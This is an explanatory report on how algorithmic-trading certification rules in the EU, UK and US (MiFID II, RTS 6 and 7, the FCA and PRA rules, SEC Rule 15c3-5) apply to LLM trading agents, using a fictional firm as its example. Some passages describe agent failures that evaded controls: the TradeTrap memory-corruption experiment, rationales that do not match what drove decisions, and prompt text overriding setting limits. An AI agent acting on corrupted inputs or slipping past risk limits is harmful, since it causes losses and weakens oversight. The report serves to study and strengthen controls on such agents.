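# Applying algorithmic trading certification rules to LLM-based financial agents

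## What certification means and what an LLM trading agent does

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides some part of an order to buy or sell shares, bonds or other financial instruments: whether to place it, when, at what price or in what quantity. Professional trading without such programs has become the exception, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance for national supervisors from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator. A faulty program can send a large number of wrong orders before anyone notices, so European, UK and US rules require the firms that run these programs to test, approve and control them.

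Regulators wrote those duties with conventional code in mind. In the past few years, developers have also built trading systems around large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to answer a written prompt with more text. In an LLM trading agent, the model reads information, decides on trades and calls tools, including one that places orders. ESMA acknowledges that neither MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms and trading venues, nor the detailed rules under it mention AI specifically. Whether a firm can still certify an agent under these rules depends on what certification means and how the agent turns information into orders.

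### Certification without a licence

Authorities in the EU, the UK and the US license firms, not individual trading algorithms. Certification here means that the firm tests its own algorithm, a person with the necessary authority inside the firm approves its use, and the firm attests to this work where a venue or supervisor requires it.

According to A-Team Insight's *Algo Certification in Electronic Financial Markets under MiFID II*, investment firms have had to certify since January 2018 that they tested their algorithms to avoid disorderly trading, explain how they tested them, and submit the results to the venues concerned. The term "certification" comes from this attestation. Without a formal standard, many firms adopted practices that regulators consider inadequate. Two firms could therefore certify similar algorithms after very different amounts of testing.

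Supervisors mostly examine a firm's procedures and records, and need not have seen an algorithm run before it trades. For *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets*, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed how firms develop, test and deploy algorithms, and interviewed traders and other front-line staff. ESMA expects firms to document their testing methods and internal authorisations well enough for a supervisor to judge compliance from the documents. In the EU and the UK, RTS 6, the regulation for firms that trade by algorithm, sets out the detailed duties. In the US, they come mainly from the Market Access Rule, which requires broker-dealers to control the risks of orders that pass through their connection to a market.

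European and UK law calls the firm that does the trading an investment firm; the nearest American equivalent is a broker-dealer. It trades with its own money or for a client, and sends orders to a trading venue, which is an exchange or a similar platform where buyers and sellers meet. Its supervisor is a national authority in each EU country, the FCA in the UK, and in the US the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) together with FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. Using an LLM usually also involves a model vendor, the company that trains the model and often runs it on its own servers. The vendor may have no dealings with a financial supervisor.

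### One order, from decision to execution

A fictional EU investment firm may buy up to 40,000 shares of a company at about €20 each, or €800,000 in total. If it tried to buy all 40,000 at once, it might exhaust the shares on offer near €20 and have to pay more for the rest. It therefore splits the whole quantity, called the parent order, into child orders of at most 5,000 shares (€100,000) each. Eight full child orders complete the purchase.

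Conventionally, a human trader decides to buy and a coded execution algorithm splits the order into smaller ones. A very simple algorithm sends an order for 5,000 shares every fifteen minutes until it has sent eight. Each order message specifies the share, the side (buy or sell), the quantity and usually a limit price, which is the most the buyer will pay. Before the message leaves the firm, it passes through pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that can stop it.

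The order enters the venue's order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. The venue's software matches a buy order at €20.00 with any sell order at €20.00 or less. If sellers offer only 3,200 shares at that price, the firm receives a partial fill of 3,200, and the other 1,800 wait in the order book until a seller appears or the firm cancels them. The firm then enters the purchase in its own book, its record of positions and cash, and reconciles that record with those of the venue and its brokers.

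European rules distinguish investment decision algorithms, which decide what to buy, from order execution algorithms, which decide how to buy it. The passage quoted in the FCA report bases this distinction on their potential effect on orderly markets. An LLM trading agent can do both jobs, and may switch between them within a single reply.

### Agents with real money in 2026

The most detailed public record comes from crypto markets. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two fleets of agents run by the researchers' own laboratory. In the first, users funded 3,505 accounts, and an agent in each traded real ether, a cryptocurrency, against twelve joke-themed tokens for 21 days in February and March 2026. The agents made about 300,000 transactions worth roughly $20 million, and 16.2% of the accounts finished in profit. That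 result is weak evidence about agents in share markets, because each trade cost 2.3% in fees and the organisers periodically eliminated the weakest token. The second fleet traded mostly with pretend money at live prices.

Retail brokers now let customers use agents in ordinary share accounts. In May, Robinhood let customers connect their own agents (Robinhood, 2026). Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for them by late September. In Germany, Scalable Capital lets customers trade through Claude and ChatGPT (Hong, 2026, *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers*).

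Institutions appear more cautious, at least in public. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, says agents are moving into "early practical deployment" at member firms and includes trade execution agents among the types that firms are beginning to explore, but gives no numbers. In October 2026, executives of three large investment managers described agents that do research and routine tasks, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*. Citadel encourages its fundamental investment teams to use AI to challenge ideas rather than to form investment theses independently. An agent with discretion over €800,000 of a regulated firm's share purchases therefore goes somewhat further than what large institutions have described, though it is not technically unusual.

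### Inside the agent

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, divides a trading agent into perception, memory, reasoning and execution. In practice, much of an agent is ordinary software around the model. The division is useful, but it can obscure this by suggesting that the model does all four.

**Inputs.** Code collects news, prices, company filings and the firm's current holdings, then selects which of them the model will receive. That selection can steer trades. In their second fleet, Barton and colleagues showed agents a short list with the top three gainers, the top three losers and the three most traded instruments. The third- and fourth-ranked gainers were statistically alike in their market state, but agents chose the third 1.75 times as often because a display setting left the fourth off the list.

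**Context.** The code combines standing instructions, the selected inputs, notes from earlier turns and a description of the available tools into one long text, called the context. The model has no other information except what it learned in training.

**Model call.** The code sends the context to the model, often over the internet to the vendor's servers. The model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), the server converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. With scores $z_i$ and a setting $T$ called temperature, the probability of token $i$ is

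$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a low temperature, the server almost always picks the highest-scoring token. The agents in the first crypto fleet ran at a temperature of 0.6. Suppose, to simplify, that the only possible tokens are "buy" and "observe" and that "buy" scores higher by 0.6. At that temperature, the server would draw "buy" about 73 times in 100 and "observe" the other 27, from the same context.

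**Memory.** A standard model call carries over nothing from earlier calls unless the code adds it. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), an experiment with simulated markets, the code saved whatever text the model wrote in a field for memory updates and pasted it word for word into the prompt for the next trading period. After three practice rounds, the model also wrote itself a set of trading rules, which the code carried forward in a file. Other designs search a database for the stored notes most relevant to the current situation. In each case, the agent's memory consists largely of text that a model wrote earlier, including any mistakes in it.

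**Tool calls.** The model returns a structured request that names a tool and fills in its fields. Ordinary code then executes or rejects the request, so the model cannot send anything to a market itself. In the first crypto fleet, each agent ended every turn with exactly one request to buy, sell or observe, along with a rationale explaining its decision. Agents in the second fleet had ten tools. The code in *Dissecting AI Trading* checked requests against the agent's budget before passing them on, and an agent that broke the budget rules lost its turn.

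**Order message.** If the request passes, the firm's code translates it into the same kind of message any other algorithm sends. The venue receives the share, whether to buy or sell, the quantity and the price, but not the agent's rationale.

An agent's configuration consists of its model version, prompts, settings, memory, tools and data feeds. These interact in ways that someone reading only the prompt would miss. Both crypto fleets gave users sliders for settings such as trading frequency, along with a box for written strategy. Barton and colleagues found that when the two conflicted, the slider kept trading within bounds in the first fleet, but the written strategy routinely overrode it in the second. A setting that looks like a limit may therefore be only another text instruction that the model considers alongside the rest.

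The fictional firm's agent runs on a vendor-hosted model and works as follows:

1. A news feed delivers an item about the company, say a large new contract.
2. The firm's code builds the context from the standing instructions, the news item, the latest price, the number of shares bought so far and the agent's earlier notes.
3. The code sends the context to the vendor. The model may first request more information, such as the current offers in the order book; the code fetches it and calls the model again.
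4. The model requests an order for 5,000 shares at no more than €20.00 and adds a rationale of a few sentences.
5. The firm's pre-trade controls compare the request with the limits of 5,000 shares and €100,000 for one order and 40,000 shares and €800,000 for the whole purchase. They stop any request that exceeds one of them.
6. The code sends the order message to the venue, which fills the order fully, partly or not at all.
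7. The firm's book records the purchase, and the agent writes a note for its next turn.
8. The cycle starts again with the next news item, until the agent holds 40,000 shares or requests no more.

The model supplies only the tool calls, the rationale and the notes. The firm can read and test everything else as it would any other software. But each turn's results feed into the next, so a small early error can spread through plans, tool results and memory and lead to actions with real consequences. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the difference between agents and models that answer one question at a time.

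### Three assumptions behind existing oversight

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* that current rules for algorithms, models and trading records rest on three assumptions, and that LLM agents violate all three. The clock-based execution algorithm easily meets them, which makes it a good comparison.

One assumption is that the logic behind a decision is written down where someone can inspect it. A reviewer can read the rule "5,000 shares every fifteen minutes, never above the limit price" and predict every order. The agent's prompt is also written down, but turning the prompt and a headline into an order depends on billions of numerical weights, which many vendors keep private and nobody can read as rules. Ren and colleagues warn against treating the agent's rationale as a substitute for this missing logic. In one test on financial classification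 tasks, models' explanations of which inputs mattered did not match the inputs that drove their answers.

Existing oversight also treats the firm's book as the system's whole state. This is nearly true of the clock-based algorithm, which tracks little more than the time and the shares already bought, and the firm can check its purchases against outside records every day. The agent's state also includes its notes. Suppose it reads on Monday that the company has won a contract and stores "outlook positive", and the news agency withdraws the story on Tuesday. On Wednesday the firm's book is correct, but the note still makes the agent more likely to buy. Daily reconciliation cannot catch this, because no broker or venue holds a second copy of the agent's notes. In an experiment called TradeTrap, which Ren and colleagues review, researchers altered one component of an agent at a time, including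 its record of its portfolio. Small changes led to extreme concentration and large losses without setting off risk controls, and corrupted memory persisted from one session to the next. Because the researchers caused these failures deliberately, the experiment shows that they can happen but not how often they do.

The remaining assumption is that a validated version does the same thing when given the same inputs, until the firm replaces it through a controlled change. *Replayable Financial Agents*, by Ren and colleagues, reports a direct test in which agents with tools repeated three kinds of finance task on unchanged inputs, for over 4,700 runs in all. The most advanced models repeated themselves in 50 to 96 percent of cases. Small models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20 to 42 percent accurate, so a firm that picks a model for its consistency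 may get one that repeats the same wrong answers. The vendor can also update a hosted model without the firm changing anything, so the version that is trading may not be the one the firm validated.

Conventional algorithms are a little less predictable than this comparison implies. Some randomize the timing of their orders to hide the firm's intentions, and firms used machine learning in trading well before they used LLMs. ESMA lists reinforcement learning and neural networks alongside generative AI as sources of trading signals. But a programmer can specify the range of a random delay, and a firm can freeze a model that it trained and hosts itself. If an agent is hosted by a vendor and keeps notes in free text, the firm may be unable to specify the range of its behavior or freeze it.

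How much this matters depends on the control. A cap of 5,000 shares per order applies to the order message, so it stops an order for 6,000 regardless of what produced it. Testing and sign-off are affected more, because they use an algorithm's past behaviour as evidence of how it will behave.

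## The European and UK procedure before an algorithm goes live

In the EU, Article 17 of MiFID II requires firms to test and control their trading algorithms. Firms need systems and controls that keep their trading systems resilient, keep trading within set limits, prevent erroneous orders and stop anyone from using the systems for market abuse. They must also plan for failures, test and monitor the systems, and notify supervisors that they trade by algorithm. RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), sets out the detailed procedure for meeting these requirements.

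The procedure predates LLMs, as ESMA sent its draft to the Commission in September 2015, according to an explanatory memorandum from the European Commission (2016). Many of the duties apply "having regard to the nature, scale and complexity" of the firm's business, which lets a small firm with simple algorithms do less. The fictional firm can make only limited use of this. Its agent may buy only €800,000 of one share, but it is more complex than most trading systems of that size.

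### Accountability and staff

A firm must decide who can approve algorithms before it develops one. Article 1 of RTS 6 requires a formal governance arrangement with clear lines of accountability, including procedures for approving the development, deployment and later updates of algorithms. It also requires firms to separate trading desks from risk control and compliance, so that traders cannot conceal unauthorised trades. According to the recitals, which explain the regulation's purpose, the arrangement should also reduce the firm's dependence on any single person or unit.

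At the fictional firm, a portfolio manager proposes the agent, a developer builds it, and the head of risk can refuse it. An LLM makes it easier to bypass this arrangement by accident. Changing a conventional algorithm's strategy usually takes a programmer, but a trader can change an agent's by editing one sentence of its prompt. If the approval procedure covers only code, nobody will review that edit.

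Article 2 requires compliance staff, who check that the firm follows the rules, to have "at least a general understanding" of how the algorithms operate and to be in continuous contact with people in the firm who have detailed technical knowledge. They must also have either access to the kill functionality, which immediately cancels unexecuted orders, or constant contact with someone who has that access.

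A compliance officer can learn in a few minutes how an algorithm that buys 5,000 shares every fifteen minutes works. For the LLM agent, the officer can learn what it reads, which tools it can call, what limits apply to its orders and how it behaved in tests. That may well amount to the general understanding that Article 2 requires. But Article 2 also calls for contact with experts inside the firm, and the people who know most about the model work for the vendor.

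In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA infers from Article 2 that trading algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain adequately how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. Article 2 itself contains neither requirement. The briefing is not binding, so a firm could argue for a narrower reading, but it would have to defend that reading to the supervisors for whom ESMA wrote the briefing.

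Article 3 requires a firm to have enough skilled staff who know its algorithms, how to monitor and test them, its trading strategies and its legal obligations. The firm must specify the skills it needs, train people who lack them and regularly evaluate whether those skills are up to date. Risk and compliance staff also need enough authority to challenge the people who run the algorithms. A firm whose developers have only tested conventional code would probably have to train or hire someone to test an LLM agent, because the agent may answer differently the next time and passing a test once is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave.

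Under Article 4, a firm stays fully responsible for software it buys and must have enough knowledge and documentation to meet that responsibility. This is difficult when a vendor treats the workings of its model as a trade secret.

### Written method and sign-off

Under Article 5, the firm must have a written method for developing and testing an algorithm before it deploys or substantially updates one. The method covers design, performance, record-keeping and approval. It also allocates responsibilities and resources, and sets out how staff seek instructions. It has to ensure that the algorithm

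- does not behave in an unintended manner;
- complies with the firm's obligations under RTS 6;
- complies with the rules and systems of the venues where it trades;
- does not contribute to disorderly trading, keeps working in stressed markets, and can be switched off there if necessary.

The first of these requirements, that the algorithm behave as intended, is the hardest to apply to an agent. For conventional code, the specification describes the intended behaviour, and a tester looks for departures from it. An agent's prompt is a poor specification. "Buy when the news is favourable" leaves unclear whether the agent should buy on a rumour, on a month-old story that the feed has resent, or on good news about a different company with a similar name. The firm therefore has to describe the intended behaviour as outcomes that a tester can count. For example, it might specify that the agent never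 sells, never buys on a story that the news agency has withdrawn, and does nothing when the feed is empty.

The firm also has to choose a pass mark. Article 5 of RTS 6 allows no tolerance, since the method must "ensure" that unintended behaviour does not occur. Much conventional software would also fail that standard if it were applied literally, and supervisors presumably do not apply it that way. Neither RTS 6 nor the ESMA briefing gives an acceptable failure rate. If the agent buys on a withdrawn news story in two tests out of a thousand, the firm must decide whether that is good enough and record why.

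A person designated by senior management must then authorise the deployment. This sign-off is the central step in what the industry calls certification. RTS 6 does not prescribe the signer's rank or qualifications, or the wording of the authorisation. It also does not expressly bar the head of the trading desk from signing for the desk's own algorithm, although Article 1's separation of tasks would make that choice hard to defend.

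The sign-off and test requirements apply only to algorithms that lead to order execution. According to a recital, this excludes pure investment decision algorithms if people carry out their orders by non-automated means. The fictional firm's agent calls a tool that places orders, so the exclusion does not cover it.

Article 5 also requires the firm to record when each material change to the software was made, who made it, who approved it and what it was. The firm can record all of this when its own developer rewrites the prompt, but may not be able to record any of it if the vendor updates the hosted model without notice.

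### Conformance testing with the venue

Conformance testing must verify that an algorithm interacts with the venue's matching logic as intended and correctly processes the data it receives from the venue. Article 6 requires the test before a firm deploys or materially updates an algorithm, when the firm first gets access to a venue, and when the venue materially changes its systems. A firm that reaches the market through another firm's connection tests against the other firm's system instead of the venue's.

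In a test, the fictional firm's code might submit a buy order for 5,000 shares at €20.00 to the venue's test system, which fills 3,200 and leaves 1,800 in the order book. The firm checks that its code has registered both numbers, cancels the remainder and waits for the venue to confirm. The firm then sends an order with an invalid price to see how the code handles a rejection.

Almost all of the conformance test checks ordinary software. The code would pass even if a random number generator replaced the model, so a pass is almost no evidence of the agent's judgement. The test involves the model only where the code has to describe a partial fill in the text that the model reads on its next turn. Suppose the agent orders 5,000 shares, and the text reports that 3,200 were bought but omits the 1,800 still waiting. The model may order another 1,800 to complete the lot, and if both orders fill,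 the firm will own 6,800 shares. The per-order limit of 5,000 shares would not stop either order. A firm that tests only the messages between its code and the venue would miss this error, so it makes sense to run the conformance test with the model connected.

### The remaining steps in RTS 6

Eleven other articles of RTS 6 apply to the firm's algorithms. Several take effect only once trading has begun, but the firm has to build the controls they require beforehand.

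- **Article 7, testing environments:** test the algorithm away from live trading systems.
- **Article 8, controlled deployment:** set limits on instruments, orders, positions and venues before launch.
- **Article 10, stress testing:** check each year that systems can handle twice their recent peak volumes.
- **Article 11, material changes:** have a designated person review each one before it takes effect.
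- **Article 12, kill functionality:** be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately.
- **Article 13, surveillance:** monitor all trading automatically for signs of market manipulation.
- **Article 14, business continuity:** plan for failures, including the loss of an external supplier.
- **Article 15, pre-trade controls:** block orders that exceed limits on price, value, volume or number of messages.
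- **Article 16, real-time monitoring:** have the trader and an independent risk function watch the algorithm as it trades.
- **Article 17, post-trade controls:** monitor market and credit risk after execution.
- **Article 18, security:** protect the systems and restrict who can use them.

### The certificate for the trading venue

The firm also has to certify its testing to the trading venue under RTS 7, a separate regulation for venues, which is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017). Article 10, in the chapter *Capacity and Resilience of Trading Venues*, obliges venues to make their members certify, before they deploy or substantially update an algorithm or strategy, that they have tested the algorithm to avoid contributing to or creating disorderly trading conditions. Members must also explain how they did so.

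Article 10 does not require members to submit their test results to venues, although a venue's own rules may require more. A-Team Insight's description of firms submitting their results therefore goes further than the article.

Venues must offer their members a way to test algorithms. They can provide a simulation that reproduces the live market as realistically as possible, including disorderly conditions, or testing symbols, which are dummy instruments that members can trade without affecting real ones. Members do not have to use either. According to a recital of RTS 7, a member's declaration is a sufficient guarantee, and the venue has no duty to validate the means of testing or its outcome.

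The certificate is thus a firm's statement about its own work, and it covers only disorderly trading. A firm could truthfully certify an agent that never floods the market with orders but regularly misreads the news, because buying 5,000 shares on a false story is a bad investment, not disorderly trading. The firm's explanation of how it tested the algorithm may be more informative than the certificate itself. Replaying historical prices would be a reasonable way to test an algorithm that trades by the clock, but if a firm reported only that test for an agent that trades on news, the explanation would show that the firm had left out the agent's main input.

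Venues check the member more closely than the algorithm, and they do not need to know whether an LLM is choosing the orders. Under RTS 7, they assess each prospective member against conditions that cover pre-trade controls, the qualifications of key staff, conformance testing and the use of the kill functionality. They also carry out a risk-based assessment of members every year and can suspend or expel those that do not comply.

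### Notice to supervisors and the UK rules

MiFID II requires a firm that engages in algorithmic trading to notify the authority in its home country and the authority responsible for any venue where it trades as a member. The notice covers the firm's algorithmic trading as a whole, so a firm that gave notice years ago, when it began using execution algorithms, does not seem to need a new one when it adds an LLM agent. An authority may first learn of the agent when it asks the firm to describe its strategies or reads a self-assessment.

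The UK kept this system when it left the EU. The FCA's *MAR 7A.3 Requirements for algorithmic trading*, part of its Market Conduct sourcebook, closely follows Article 17. A firm that is a member of a trading venue must notify the FCA immediately if it engages in algorithmic trading in the UK or the European Economic Area. If the FCA asks, the firm has 14 days to describe its strategies, trading limits and tests, and to provide evidence that its controls and continuity plans meet the rules. A firm cannot easily reconstruct months of testing in two weeks, so the deadline in effect requires it to keep its records in order from the start.

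RTS 6 also remains in force in the UK. Article 9 of the FCA's version, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), was reworded in October 2025 to refer to UK law instead of the European directive, but the steps a firm has to take are the same.

Banks and the largest investment firms have a second supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England. Its supervisory statement SS5/18, *Algorithmic trading* (2018), covers governance, the approval of algorithms, testing and deployment, inventories and documentation, and risk controls. The PRA expects the firm's governing body to explicitly approve the framework for algorithmic trading, and expects the firm to identify the senior manager responsible for it. At these firms, responsibility for an agent therefore extends beyond the developer and the trader to a named senior manager.

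Neither the FCA nor the European Commission appears to have proposed changes to RTS 6 itself in 2026, but both have proposals that would affect related rules. The FCA's consultation paper, *Supporting equity market transparency and considering market structure developments* (2026), closed for comments on 16 October, and the FCA aims to publish final rules in the first half of 2027. According to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*, the proposals would transfer provisions of the UK version of RTS 7 into the Market Conduct sourcebook. The duty of UK firms to certify their tests may then move to a different rulebook.

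In the EU, the Commission published a package of market reforms on 4 December 2025 (PwC Legal). It would move key provisions on trading venues from MiFID II into a directly applicable regulation and give ESMA some supervision of significant venues (Arendt, *EU Commission proposes radical overhaul of trading and post-trading infrastructures*). The package is still before the European Parliament, which published amendments to the main regulation in August (MLex, *Key market-integration regulation amendments published by EU Parliament*, 2026). A firm launching an agent this winter can work from the existing text of RTS 6.

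### The annual self-assessment

Article 9 of RTS 6 requires the firm to review its algorithmic trading once a year and issue a validation report. The review covers the firm's algorithms, systems and strategies, its governance and approval framework, its continuity arrangements, and its overall compliance with Article 17 of MiFID II. The risk management function writes the report with help from technical staff and informs the compliance function of any deficiencies. Internal audit, where the firm has one, audits the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must remedy any deficiencies it finds.

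RTS 6 does not require a new validation report before each launch. If the firm finishes its report in January and launches the agent in February, the agent may trade for eleven months before a report covers it, and the vendor could replace the underlying model several times in that time. Until the next report, the firm must rely on the initial tests and sign-off and any review of later changes.

In its briefing, ESMA expects a firm's self-assessment to go through RTS 6 article by article, state whether the firm considers itself compliant with each relevant one, and give a clear rationale for the overall conclusion. ESMA also clarifies an ambiguity in Article 9, which requires an analysis of "compliance with the criteria" in an annex to RTS 6. Those criteria describe the nature, scale and complexity of the business. ESMA advises firms to take them into account when writing the assessment,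 but they are not requirements to pass or fail.

Omissions are easier to spot in this format than in a general essay on the firm's approach to AI. For the fictional firm, an honest entry under Article 4 might be: "Not yet compliant. The vendor does not inform us of changes to the hosted model. We are negotiating a notice period and will test the agent daily until we have one." ESMA advises supervisors to examine how firms take their use of AI into account in the self-assessment, so supervisors are likely to read such an entry closely.

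The briefing grew out of a 2022 flash crash in Nordic share markets that had nothing to do with LLMs. After the crash, ESMA and the national authorities carried out a joint supervisory exercise on pre-trade controls in 2024. It found that most firms had built these controls into their trading and risk management, but implemented and governed them in different ways, some of which were not robust. ESMA then wrote guidance on these controls and on governance, testing and outsourcing, where national supervisors had also diverged. Because the exercise examined pre-trade controls, it gives weaker support to the briefing's short passages on AI, which probably draw more on ESMA's general experience and its discussions with supervisors.

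The briefing is not even subject to the "comply or explain" procedure, which requires national authorities to state whether they will follow an ESMA guideline and, if not, why. But ESMA encourages the authorities to use the briefing when they authorise firms, review a group of firms on one theme or inspect a firm on site. A firm can ignore the briefing without breaking a rule, but it should be ready to show how else it meets RTS 6.

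### How ten UK firms comply

The best public evidence of how firms apply RTS 6 is the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The FCA selected ten small, medium-sized and large principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. It read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents to see whether the firm had addressed every part of RTS 6, how good the assessment was and what evidence supported it. It then requested data from the firms and met with them to examine specific areas more closely.

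Most of the ten firms the FCA reviewed understood their obligations well, and their self-assessments had improved since its previous review in 2018. Many kept a detailed inventory of each algorithm's intended behaviour, its owner, the people approved to operate it and the markets where it traded. New algorithms often needed approval from many parts of the business. Firms then introduced them slowly, and some began with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, however minor. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls.

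The weaknesses are more relevant to LLM agents. At some firms, compliance staff knew too little about algorithmic trading to challenge it effectively, and some had a weak understanding of the pre-trade controls. An LLM agent would widen that gap, since the same staff would also have to judge prompts, stored notes and statistical test results. Some self-assessments skipped parts of RTS 6. The FCA's two examples are IT outsourcing and compliance training, and a firm with a vendor-hosted agent depends heavily on both.

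Simulation testing, in which a firm runs the algorithm in an artificial market, also varied. Some firms updated their scenarios soon after each new episode of market stress. Others used unsophisticated simulations, covered few scenarios or had no formal testing policy. At some firms, testers concentrated on whether the algorithm worked, and the firm gave more attention to the risk of abusive behaviour in its surveillance after the trades.

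Most of the ten firms ran their own algorithms in their own test environments, but those that used third-party algorithms relied on the vendor's simulation tests. Some also had a poor technical understanding of how the vendor had developed the algorithm. RTS 6 allows a firm to use a vendor's testing environment, provided the firm retains full responsibility for the testing. Relying on the tests of a specialist trading algorithm vendor is at least understandable, because that vendor has tested a finished trading product. An LLM vendor has tested a general-purpose model without the fictional firm's prompt, news feed or order tool, so the firm has no vendor test of the agent to rely on.

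The review is limited as evidence because it covers only ten firms and the FCA mostly writes "some" or "many" instead of giving numbers. It also does not mention LLMs, and firms that write most of their own code differ from a firm that rents a model. The follow-up was modest. The FCA gave every firm individual feedback and, where it thought appropriate, used attestations, which are formal statements in which a firm confirms that it is making the required improvements. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a response to a freedom of information request, shows that the regulator used attestations with two of the ten firms. As of September 2025, it had sent no further data requests.

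### The fictional firm's go-live file

No authority requires a single file, but the fictional firm would be wise to collect its documents in one place before the agent sends its first order. The file might contain the following items, which are based on the rules and the better practice among the ten UK firms.

| Document | Basis | Content for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | FCA good practice | Purpose, intended behaviour, owner, approved operators, venue |
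| Responsibilities | RTS 6, Article 1 | The portfolio manager owns the agent, the developer maintains it, and the head of risk can refuse or stop it |
| Staff record | RTS 6, Articles 2 and 3 | Who in compliance understands the agent, who can halt it, and what training they have had |
| Vendor documents | RTS 6, Article 4 | Contract, model documentation, terms for model updates, and a list of what the vendor will not disclose |
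| Test method | RTS 6, Article 5 | Intended behaviour as countable outcomes, pass marks and the reasons for them |
| Test reports | RTS 6, Articles 5 and 7 | All results, including failures, with the exact configuration tested |
| Conformance record | RTS 6, Article 6 | Results for full fills, partial fills, cancellations and rejections, with the model connected |
| Launch limits | RTS 6, Article 8 | One share, one venue, a maximum price and number of orders; 5,000 shares and €100,000 per order; 40,000 shares and €800,000 in total |
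| Authorisation | RTS 6, Article 5 | Name of the designated person, date, and the configuration that this person approved |
| Venue certificate | RTS 7, Article 10 | Declaration of testing against disorderly trading, and the means used |
| Supervisory notice | MiFID II, Article 17 | Copy of the firm's notice that it engages in algorithmic trading |

A file for the clock-based algorithm would have the same rows, and most of them would be shorter.

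The authorisation needs the most careful drafting for the agent. If senior management designates the head of risk to give it, that person cannot honestly write "I have reviewed the agent's trading logic and found it sound", because nobody can review it in that sense. The head of risk could more defensibly name the configuration, report how often the agent departed from its intended behaviour in the tests, state that the pre-trade controls blocked every order above the limits, and set an expiry date for the approval. RTS 6 does not require an expiry date, but the firm has good reason to add one because it cannot be sure how long the vendor will keep serving the model it tested.

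## The US procedure for controlling market access

No US securities rule requires anyone to sign an authorisation like that for an individual algorithm. The nearest equivalent is a certificate that a broker-dealer's chief executive signs each year, covering the firm's controls over all the orders it sends to a market. US rules apply much more to the broker-dealer's connection to the market than to the programs that use it.

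The main rule is SEC Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. Before the SEC adopted it in November 2010, some broker-dealers let customers trade under the broker-dealer's own market identifier without checking the orders first, a practice known as naked access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the release that adopted the rule, illustrates the danger with a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

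A broker-dealer has market access if it can trade on an exchange or a similar platform as a member or subscriber. It is then legally responsible for all activity under its identifier, including its customers' trades. FINRA's *Market Access* lists shares, share options, exchange-traded funds, debt securities and security-based swaps among the instruments covered.

Suppose the fictional firm wants its agent to buy a US-listed share. The firm is not a member of a US exchange, so it sends the orders through a US broker-dealer. The Market Access Rule requires the broker-dealer to control the orders but does not expressly require it to find out whether an LLM chose them.

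### Financial and regulatory controls

The broker-dealer's financial controls must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker-dealer itself, over a preset total credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of line or because they duplicate earlier orders. The broker-dealer must check for such mistakes both order by order and over short periods, since a malfunctioning program may send thousands of orders that each look normal.

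The regulatory controls must block orders that break a pre-entry rule, such as a trading halt, and orders in securities the customer may not trade. They must also keep unauthorised people out of the trading systems and send surveillance staff an immediate report of each execution.

According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), these controls apply to all orders, whether a trader enters them by hand or a computer generates them from "a pre-programmed set of instructions". An LLM agent fits neither description well, but "all orders" leaves little room to argue that its orders are exempt. The answers are the views of SEC staff, and the Commission has not approved them.

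The staff also said that a broker-dealer's check must reject a bad order before it leaves for the exchange. The broker-dealer may not send the order and then try to cancel it quickly, because the order might trade first.

The rule leaves dollar limits to the broker-dealer, which chooses them after looking into the customer's business, finances and trading patterns, and must be able to justify its choice. That inquiry is harder when the customer trades through a new agent. The fictional firm could supply years of records from its clock-based algorithm, but the agent has no such history. Even after the agent has traded for a few months, a change of model could make its record a poor guide. The broker-dealer might reasonably start with a limit just above the value of the whole purchase and raise it later.

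### Direct and exclusive control

The broker-dealer must have "direct and exclusive control" of the required controls. In practice, it must be able to monitor them directly, and nobody else may adjust them during the trading day. The fictional firm's own cap of 5,000 shares per order is useful, but the US broker-dealer cannot count it towards compliance because the customer could change it.

A broker-dealer may use another company's risk software if that company is independent of the customer. The broker-dealer must investigate how the software works and cannot rely on the vendor's assurances alone, even when the vendor is an exchange. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, describes firms that did not understand their vendors' controls and firms that let an exchange set their financial limits.

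A vendor-hosted LLM probably could not serve as one of the required controls, because the broker-dealer does not have exclusive control of the check if the vendor can replace the model without asking. The staff answers allow a firm to add controls that it does not control exclusively, provided the required ones are in place, so the broker-dealer could still use the model as an extra check.

As the one exception to exclusive control, a broker-dealer may hand specific regulatory controls, but never financial controls, to a customer that is itself a registered broker-dealer and knows the final customer better. This requires a written contract and a thorough review, and the broker-dealer that provides the access remains ultimately responsible.

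### The annual review and the chief executive's certificate

At least once a year, the broker-dealer must review its market access business under written procedures and document the review. The chief executive then certifies that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

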